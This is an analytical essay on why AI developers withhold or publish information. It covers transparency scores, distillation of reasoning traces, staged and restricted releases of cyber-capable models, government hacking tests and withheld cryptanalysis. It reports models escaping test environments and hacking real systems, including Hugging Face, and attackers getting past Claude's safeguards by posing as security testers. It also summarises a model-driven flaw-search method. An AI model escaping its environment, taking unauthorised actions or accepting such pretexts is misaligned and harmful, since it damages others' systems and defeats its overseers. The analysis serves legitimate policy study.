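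Google DeepMind, long known for open research, tightened its rules too. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times described the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and management could hold some papers back for six months. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. It also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged the policy change.

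The pressure on DeepMind to put products first has since grown. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models had fallen behind the leading American ones. That month Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory through its more open years, became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company (Google, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Neither event shows whether DeepMind has changed its publication rules again, but a company trying to catch up is unlikely to have relaxed them.

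### Measuring the change

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover what went into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself (design, abilities, risks), and what happens after release. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure.

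| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of the information | Public documents | Reports by the companies | Reports by seven companies; researchers compiled the other six |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine exactly as they were, and made several of the others stricter. It also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

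The rise in 2024 also calls for caution, because much of it came from previously unpublished information that companies disclosed in reports the researchers had begun to request. The share of companies agreeing to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still among the three most open companies. Meta adequately answered 57% of the questions about computing power in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and 22% in 2025, while OpenAI went from 14% to zero. Those questions changed relatively little between the two editions. The average across companies rose from 17% to 26% because IBM and Writer,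 which mainly serve businesses, scored 100%. The other eleven averaged 12%. Wan and colleagues add that the developers thought to use the most computing power reveal the least about it.

Paper counts also show how little many AI companies publish. The Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis. His team examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half the companies had none, and all 317 together produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had published five or more such papers.

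The count doesn't establish that publishing has declined, because many of these companies may never have published much. It also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, and the blog posts and technical reports in which firms now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results.

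### Copying a model through its answers

A company that keeps its training method secret can still give away much of what the method achieved, because a competitor can distil the company's model by training its own model on the answers. The competitor needs only an account or somebody else's saved conversations with the model.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which makes distillation more effective. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this effect by training "student" models on coding and defensive security work. Students that learned from the exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries.

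OpenAI has therefore made its models' full reasoning much harder to extract. In its internal tests, attempts to obtain hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Its software now checks whether the model is leaking reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. If a user edits an earlier message, the software also deletes the reasoning that followed, so the user can't ask the model to explain that reasoning under a new pretext.

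These measures followed a series of accusations against Chinese developers. In September, Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents then found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

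Martindale notes that companies may find it fairly easy to stop direct attacks but much harder to stop copiers from buying other people's conversations. Hiding the reasoning helps with both, because customers can't resell text they never received.

Making one company's model harder to copy does little to protect an American lead if another company's model is easier to copy. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese firms turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. A Chinese laboratory needs only one good source, so all the leading companies would have to act together to protect that lead. Each company still benefits from being harder to copy than its competitors.

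Hiding a model's reasoning may keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but it also makes accidents with the original model harder to catch. O'Shei points out that customers pay for the reasoning and use it to see when an automated process is going wrong. For example, a customer whose model is about to delete the wrong files might notice from the reasoning in time to stop it.

### Chinese laboratories that publish and compete

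If rivalry forced developers into secrecy, Chinese laboratories should be secretive too. They compete with American companies and with each other, under American limits on their supply of chips. But several of them publish weights and describe their methods in more detail than the American leaders do. The 2025 index shows the contrast, here as the share of questions in each area that a company answered adequately:

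| | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | DeepSeek (R1) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 44% | 11% |
| Properties of the training data | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese companies reveal more about how they made the model, while the American companies reveal more about its risks and what they have done about them. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's low total scores therefore don't reflect how open they are about their methods.

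Part of the explanation is probably that a developer in second place has less to lose by publishing. The leader may already know its best methods, while open weights bring it users, reputation and engineers who want their work to be known. Open weights also let customers run a model on their own machines, which helps a developer that can't get enough chips to serve everyone. Foreign customers may also prefer running the model themselves to sending their data to a server in China. These reasons are all commercial, and they don't require a company to care less about winning.

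Developers were still releasing open-weight models in 2026. In July, the release of one Chinese model, Kimi K3, set off an intense policy debate in the United States, described in Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). But developers can keep releasing weights while disclosing less about their models. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all three developers with open flagship models were among the top four in the 2023 index. By 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all ranked in the bottom half, though they published weights. The accusations of distillation give Chinese laboratories a new reason to say less about their training data, especially since Reuters drew on the laboratories' own papers and patents for evidence.

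Rivalry therefore doesn't make every competitor secretive. A narrower claim fits better, which is that companies hide their methods when they think they are ahead and publish them when they are trying to catch up. IBM also fits this claim, since it scored 95 in 2025 and disclosed that one of its small models cost about $10 million to build, but it sells mainly to businesses and was not competing to have the most capable model. A clear lead by a Chinese laboratory would be a stronger test, because the claim predicts that the laboratory would stop publishing its methods.

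### Telling the motives apart

Commercial secrecy, national rivalry and fear of misuse all give a company reasons to keep quiet, but about different things and towards different people.

| | Commercial secrecy | National rivalry | Fear of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should not learn it | Competitors in any country | The rival state and its companies | Anyone likely to cause harm |
| What to withhold first | Whatever is valuable or embarrassing | Methods, and news of which ideas work | Weights, usable tools and dangerous instructions |
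| What can still come out | Good test scores and outdated methods | Almost anything, to trusted laboratories at home | Model size, cost and most safety results |

Commercial secrecy best explains why OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4. The model's size and the number of chips OpenAI used would be useless to a fraudster, unlike the model itself, which OpenAI sold to the public. If OpenAI had withheld these details for fear of misuse, it would have been more careful with access to the model than with the details. National rivalry could explain hiding the method, but Sutskever spoke of commercial rivals. The safety reason has some merit, since another developer could use the method to build a similar model without safeguards. Some researchers also withhold methods to avoid speeding up AI in general. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's carbon footprint.

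Safety concerns are an even weaker explanation for DeepMind's rules. A paper that makes Gemini look bad is no more useful to a criminal than a favorable one. A six-month delay can give defenders time to prepare, as in the disclosure of software flaws, but the reported rules include no reference to defenders. Six months is also long enough for a competitor to lose much of the benefit of a new method. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes another policy with the same effect, contracts that kept some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year.

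Patents offer AI companies little protection, which makes secrecy more attractive. The researcher Nur Ahmed, quoted in the article on AI start-ups, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still own it. Google patented parts of the Transformer design that it published in 2017, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, says nobody pays Google to use the design.

Apart from the three motives, legal risk and haste explain some of the missing information. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and still had not published one when Fortune (2025) covered the omission that April. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research model came weeks late. A company with any of the three motives could still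 publish most of its safety results, so a late card suggests that staff were rushing to release the product. Governments have since begun to require some of these reports.

OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning text is the most ambiguous case. OpenAI says the text could spread dual-use abilities such as offensive hacking, and its experiment supports part of that argument, since student models trained on the exact reasoning did perform better. But a competitor's product would improve in the same way. Hiding the text from American customers as well as Chinese ones looks commercial, but a company worried only about China might have to do the same because intermediaries can resell conversations. The motives would be easier to separate if OpenAI gave the full text to vetted customers who agreed not to train models on it. Refusing even them would suggest that it was protecting more than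 public safety. Fear of misuse is a more plausible explanation for the models that companies announced in 2026 but kept from the public.

Outside evaluators provide a similar test, because a company can show them dangerous details without making those details public. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against openness. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed an account from two unnamed people that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought strict control over what such evaluators could publish. Both companies had recently promised evaluators independence. They reportedly feared that evaluators working inside them would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.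 Such a ban could help protect one American company's secrets from another, but would do little to keep them from criminals or China.

Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says that reviewers it has already worked with decide what to publish, and that it keeps a right of approval only with new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI says that it removes confidential details but does not approve whole reports, and that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts. Allowing reviewers to disclose large cuts is useful whatever the motive, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

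## Announcing a dangerous capability while restricting the model

A developer can announce what a model can do but give access only to selected security teams. The announcement warns defenders, and the restriction should give them time to act before attackers can use the model. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, and three leading developers did it in 2026, when the main worry was hacking.

### GPT-2

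On February 14, 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a paper on the model and released a small version, but withheld the full version and the training data.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on November 5. Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and let a few research groups study the larger versions.

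On August 22, before OpenAI released its full model, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. It did about as well as GPT-2 on standard tests of text prediction. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Neither had worked on language models before, and they argued that anyone with bad intentions and some money could do the same. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published enough of the method for others to repeat the work.

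When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but had not found any doing so. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The staged release probably explains little of the apparent lack of misuse, because anyone could download the Brown copy during the last 11 weeks. More likely, OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger.

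### What Anthropic revealed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. In March, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model that posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). So the public already knew of the model when Anthropic announced it on April 7 and said it would not make it generally available.

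According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's 244-page *System Card* (2026) gives the reasons for restricting the model. The model had found zero-days (flaws that the software's makers did not know about) in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require the restriction, so Anthropic imposed it on its own judgment and could have reversed it on its own judgment too.

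Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 hacking challenges from a public test called Cybench. The model solved each one in all ten attempts, so the test can no longer measure progress. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws from a short description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. The 181 successes include repeated attacks on the same flaws. The test in the system card consisted of 250 attempts on one component of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox (a barrier that contains an attack) or its other outer defences. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla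 had already fixed. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when those two were removed. It exploited four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

Anthropic disclosed much less about how it had built the model. It described the training data in one sentence that could apply to most language models. It also withheld the research advances behind the jump in ability, though it told some outside reviewers more.

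Carlini and colleagues published how they searched for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and they began with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

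### Describing flaws without giving them away

Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, so Carlini and colleagues could publish details of very few. They fully described one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, because its developers had fixed it. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

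They disclosed much less about an unfixed flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets many customers share one computer in a data centre. They revealed that a malicious customer could use the flaw to write to the shared computer's memory, and that Mythos Preview had not managed a full attack. They left out the product's name and printed a hash, as in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. They planned to publish the details within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the product's maker.

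Even this description may have revealed too much. Carlini and colleagues mentioned that the product was written in a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, which rules out most virtual machine monitors. The writer whom Schneier quoted on AI and disclosure had agents find a flaw from a rough idea of its subject, which was a weaker clue than the one Carlini and colleagues gave.

### Project Glasswing

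Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

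Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block any of it, since a defender may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is serious. For general release, it planned to block clearly malicious requests, such as one for a computer worm, and many or most requests to write attacks. The company could let the partners do more with the model because it restricted who could use it.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water and health care, which the first group had barely covered. The original partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, so its roughly 200 partners made up at most one in a thousand.

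The company also promised all customers models of the same class within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*. But when it announced the expansion, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release, so keeping the promise depended on developing them within weeks. The successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, did follow, and the US government had Anthropic suspend access to both for a time. Anthropic later rated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet at cyber tasks.

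### What the AI Security Institute found

Most of the evidence that a restricted model is dangerous comes from the company restricting it. The best independent check is a series of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

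| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Solved |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
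| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never solved |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had the model attack a test network, but the network had no active defenders, the model started with access to it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks. The model failed another test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of its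 skill with industrial equipment.

Shah (2026) reports the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six successes could easily be luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

The objection about weak defences only partly applies to Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards,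 so the result better indicates what someone who stole the weights could do than what an ordinary customer could do.

These tests show that the companies' warnings about capability were broadly right, but also that such warnings quickly go out of date. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

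### Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI's next restriction applied to its own staff as well as the public. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is the top risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might find zero-days and write exploits for them on its own, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026). It continued to test the model, but paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed the wider release. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) describes this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back development for security reasons.

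OpenAI announced a possible capability when the evaluations behind the pause were only days old. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it and could report specific flaws. An early announcement like OpenAI's gives defenders more time but much less information to act on.

OpenAI had become more cautious because of an accident in July, when two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It cited the accident and the early results on Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs.

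Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by September 1 OpenAI was preparing a broad release, with the most powerful cyber tools reserved for a limited group of testers. A version with safeguards was available to the public by early December at the latest. This approach withholds one ability instead of the whole model, so people who want help with chemistry or bookkeeping don't have to wait. But it depends on safeguards, which clever users may get around, whereas Glasswing mostly depended on choosing trustworthy partners.

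AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on September 30 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" and gave access only to selected users.

On November 30, Anthropic announced another delay, this time of six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's classifiers, programs that detect misuse, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model because it might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Amodei wanted to push other developers to call for a broader halt, so the announcement addressed competitors and lawmakers as much as people who defend networks.

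### Misuse that had already happened

Anthropic had documented serious misuse of its earlier, public models. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them.

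Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the spying campaign. The attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. This is a good argument for checking who customers are, because a model often can't distinguish a real tester from a fake one. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down, but a more reliable model would remove that obstacle.

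These cases show that criminals and spies will use the models they can get, but not how much harm Mythos Preview would have done, since nobody outside the selected group had it. The closest evidence is the zero-day attack that Google believes criminals or spies developed with AI, because Mythos Preview is best at finding unknown flaws and writing attacks on them.

Companies also had to consider attacks that no person had ordered. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped from test environments, and some had hacked real systems. Keeping a model from customers does not prevent such accidents inside the company, so OpenAI and Anthropic limited their employees' use too.

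### How much time restriction bought

Restricting a model helps defenders mainly until attackers can get something equally capable elsewhere. The waits below run from each public announcement to early December 2026.

| Restricted model | Announced | Comparable model generally available | Comparable model with open weights | Evidence for "comparable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | 189 days (Brown copy) | 189 days (Brown copy) | Similar scores on text-prediction tests |
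| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | At most 23 days (GPT-5.5) | Not established after 242 days | AI Security Institute tests; weaker for writing attacks |
| Astra | August 7, 2026 | Under four months (Astra with safeguards) | Not established after 120 days | Same model without its full cyber tools |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | Not established | Not established | No result on Zero Energy yet |
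| Anthropic's delayed model | November 30, 2026 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | None yet |

The figure for Mythos Preview depends heavily on what "comparable" means. The institute found that GPT-5.5 performed similarly in cyberattacks and was the second model to solve The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. By this measure, defenders had little more than three weeks. Landolt and colleagues' simulations had put the best head start at about 168 days, and organisations typically take about three months to patch flaws that attackers are already using.

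Tests of how well models write attacks give a longer estimate. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 fixed flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of them. The only other model to gain full control did so for two, using its own special software. On a larger test of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The team works for Anthropic, but academics built both tests. Writing attacks was also the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Judged by ExploitBench, the restriction had therefore delayed wider access to this level of ability by at least 45 days as of May 22, when these results came out.

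Anthropic's forecasts fit this stricter standard. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, even though the institute had already found GPT-5.5 comparable in April.

It is harder to date when open-weight models reach this capability, because the evidence covers only part of the skill. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) reports that by mid-April the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. In May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more help from its user. In AISLE's later test, an open-weight model rediscovered about two-thirds of the flaws, but only when it was directed to the right files. These results don't show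 that an open-weight model could take over a network by itself.

The public version of Astra is the same model as the restricted one. If its safeguards hold, the restriction is still working, but anyone who can get past them may have most of the restricted ability. The Information reported in October that Chinese laboratories were distilling Astra heavily, which suggests that many people had access within three months of the pause. By December the institute had tested only OpenAI's models on the hardest network, so nobody can yet compare Astra with Google's model there.

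If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the pace the institute measured, it grows by only about 23% in six weeks. Anthropic can improve its classifiers in that time, but hospitals and banks won't be able to replace much old equipment.

### Were the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable the model is. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar claim about GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Anthropic also had money at stake. It announced the expansion of Glasswing one day after disclosing its plans to sell shares.

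The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, replied that a bluff would quickly have backfired. Anthropic had published specific flaws, and some of the world's largest technology and security firms were using the model and would have noticed if it didn't work. The institute's tests are stronger evidence than the firms' use of the model, because the firms benefited from belonging to an exclusive programme. Together, this evidence rules out the idea that Anthropic made up the capability.

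It is less clear that the capability required such a tight restriction, because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to everyone within weeks. OpenAI's safeguards may have made that reasonable, or the company may have taken a risk that Anthropic would not. Either way, a true warning can also be good publicity. Expensive actions are a better sign of sincerity than statements, and OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's delays were both expensive.

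### Large firms first

Schneier accepted that it made sense to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but objected to a private company deciding whose systems to defend first. Models work best on the kind of code they saw most in training, such as browsers and the Linux operating system, and are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise, while the defenders in that field had no access to the model.

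Small organisations benefit when large ones repair shared software. A village clinic that uses Chrome gets the same update as a multinational bank, but Google will not repair the software in the clinic's scanner. The June expansion partly met this objection by adding health care and utilities, though it still favoured organisations whose code many others rely on.

Schneier wanted wider access for academics and specialists. One reader of his essay asked what would happen once professors shared the model with their graduate students. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of partners. If each partner independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Such a leak would be much less serious than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic runs the model on machines it controls and can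 cut off a stolen account. That makes a fairly large programme defensible, especially if specialists get access for limited tasks.

### What outsiders could check

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public could see the model's successes but not its failures. Schneier noted that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Other researchers had found that AI systems which catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing false ones in code that has already been fixed. If Mythos Preview often reported false flaws, attackers would still need experts to sort through its findings, and the model would be less dangerous than it looked.

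Anthropic has since partly answered Schneier's question, reporting that external reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. But Carlini and colleagues had used another copy of the model to discard doubtful reports before people saw them, so a figure like this doesn't give the rate for the unfiltered output he asked about. The filtered rate is still more relevant for judging the danger, because an attacker can use the same filter.

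Outsiders could check the exploit tests without anyone releasing the model or an unfixed flaw. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave the full transcripts to the academics who had designed it, and they verified the results. More broadly, Schneier proposed making companies publish overall performance figures and submit to independent audits. Audits could establish what a company's model can do, but not whether the company had chosen the right partners.

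### What the announcement told rivals

An announcement can show rivals that a goal is achievable, as Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union. It can also show them whose model to steal or distil. The announcement of Mythos Preview probably revealed little new. GPT-5.5 came out too soon afterwards for OpenAI to have built it in response. Carlini and colleagues reported that they had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading laboratory was already pursuing and would have noticed in its own models.

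The published search procedure may have helped attackers more, because anyone can use it with another model. It was simple enough that a competent security team could have worked it out, but a less skilled criminal may have learned something from it. Defenders needed the same instructions to search their own code, and most defenders were not Glasswing partners.

Laboratories further behind are a harder case, because learning that general training was enough could settle whether they build a separate hacking model or put all their computing power into a better general one. Anthropic could have left that detail out and still warned software makers to prepare.

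## The code-breaking results withheld in 2026

The restricted models of 2026 mostly threatened software, and a software maker can release a repaired browser within days. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption or digital signature method takes much longer to repair, because every product that uses the method shares it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results in cryptanalysis, the search for such weaknesses, on one kind of cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in other cryptography, which is in use now, but withheld the methods.

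### Why Anthropic could publish the lattice results

A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic today, so cryptographers have prepared replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The leading kind uses lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is extremely hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. Structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern, make cryptography faster and more compact, but attackers may be able to exploit the pattern. The US standards institute, NIST, based two of its new standards on structured lattices: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

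On November 16 Anthropic sent its AI-assisted results to several outside cryptographers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government also saw the results before publication. The cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members, mostly academics, advise on how to disclose a break and warn the people affected.

Anthropic's main result is an attack on structured lattices that would run on a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers and judged the attack far short of compromising the NIST standards. Cryptographers had expected these systems to become much harder to break as designers scaled them up, but for one way of scaling, the attack makes the difficulty rise far more slowly. Such an attack can still require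 an enormous amount of computation even before the systems are scaled up.

To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²), where n is the size of each structured block.

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^512 steps | 2^2,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^3,380 steps |

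The new attack needs less computation than earlier ones only in the last row, where both are impractical. The real standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks, so they stay in the first row. The group estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. Anthropic also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

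The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. It therefore recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and building systems that let engineers replace the cryptography quickly. Publication was useful because many organisations had not yet adopted the new standards and could still follow this advice cheaply. Attackers could not use the result in the meantime.

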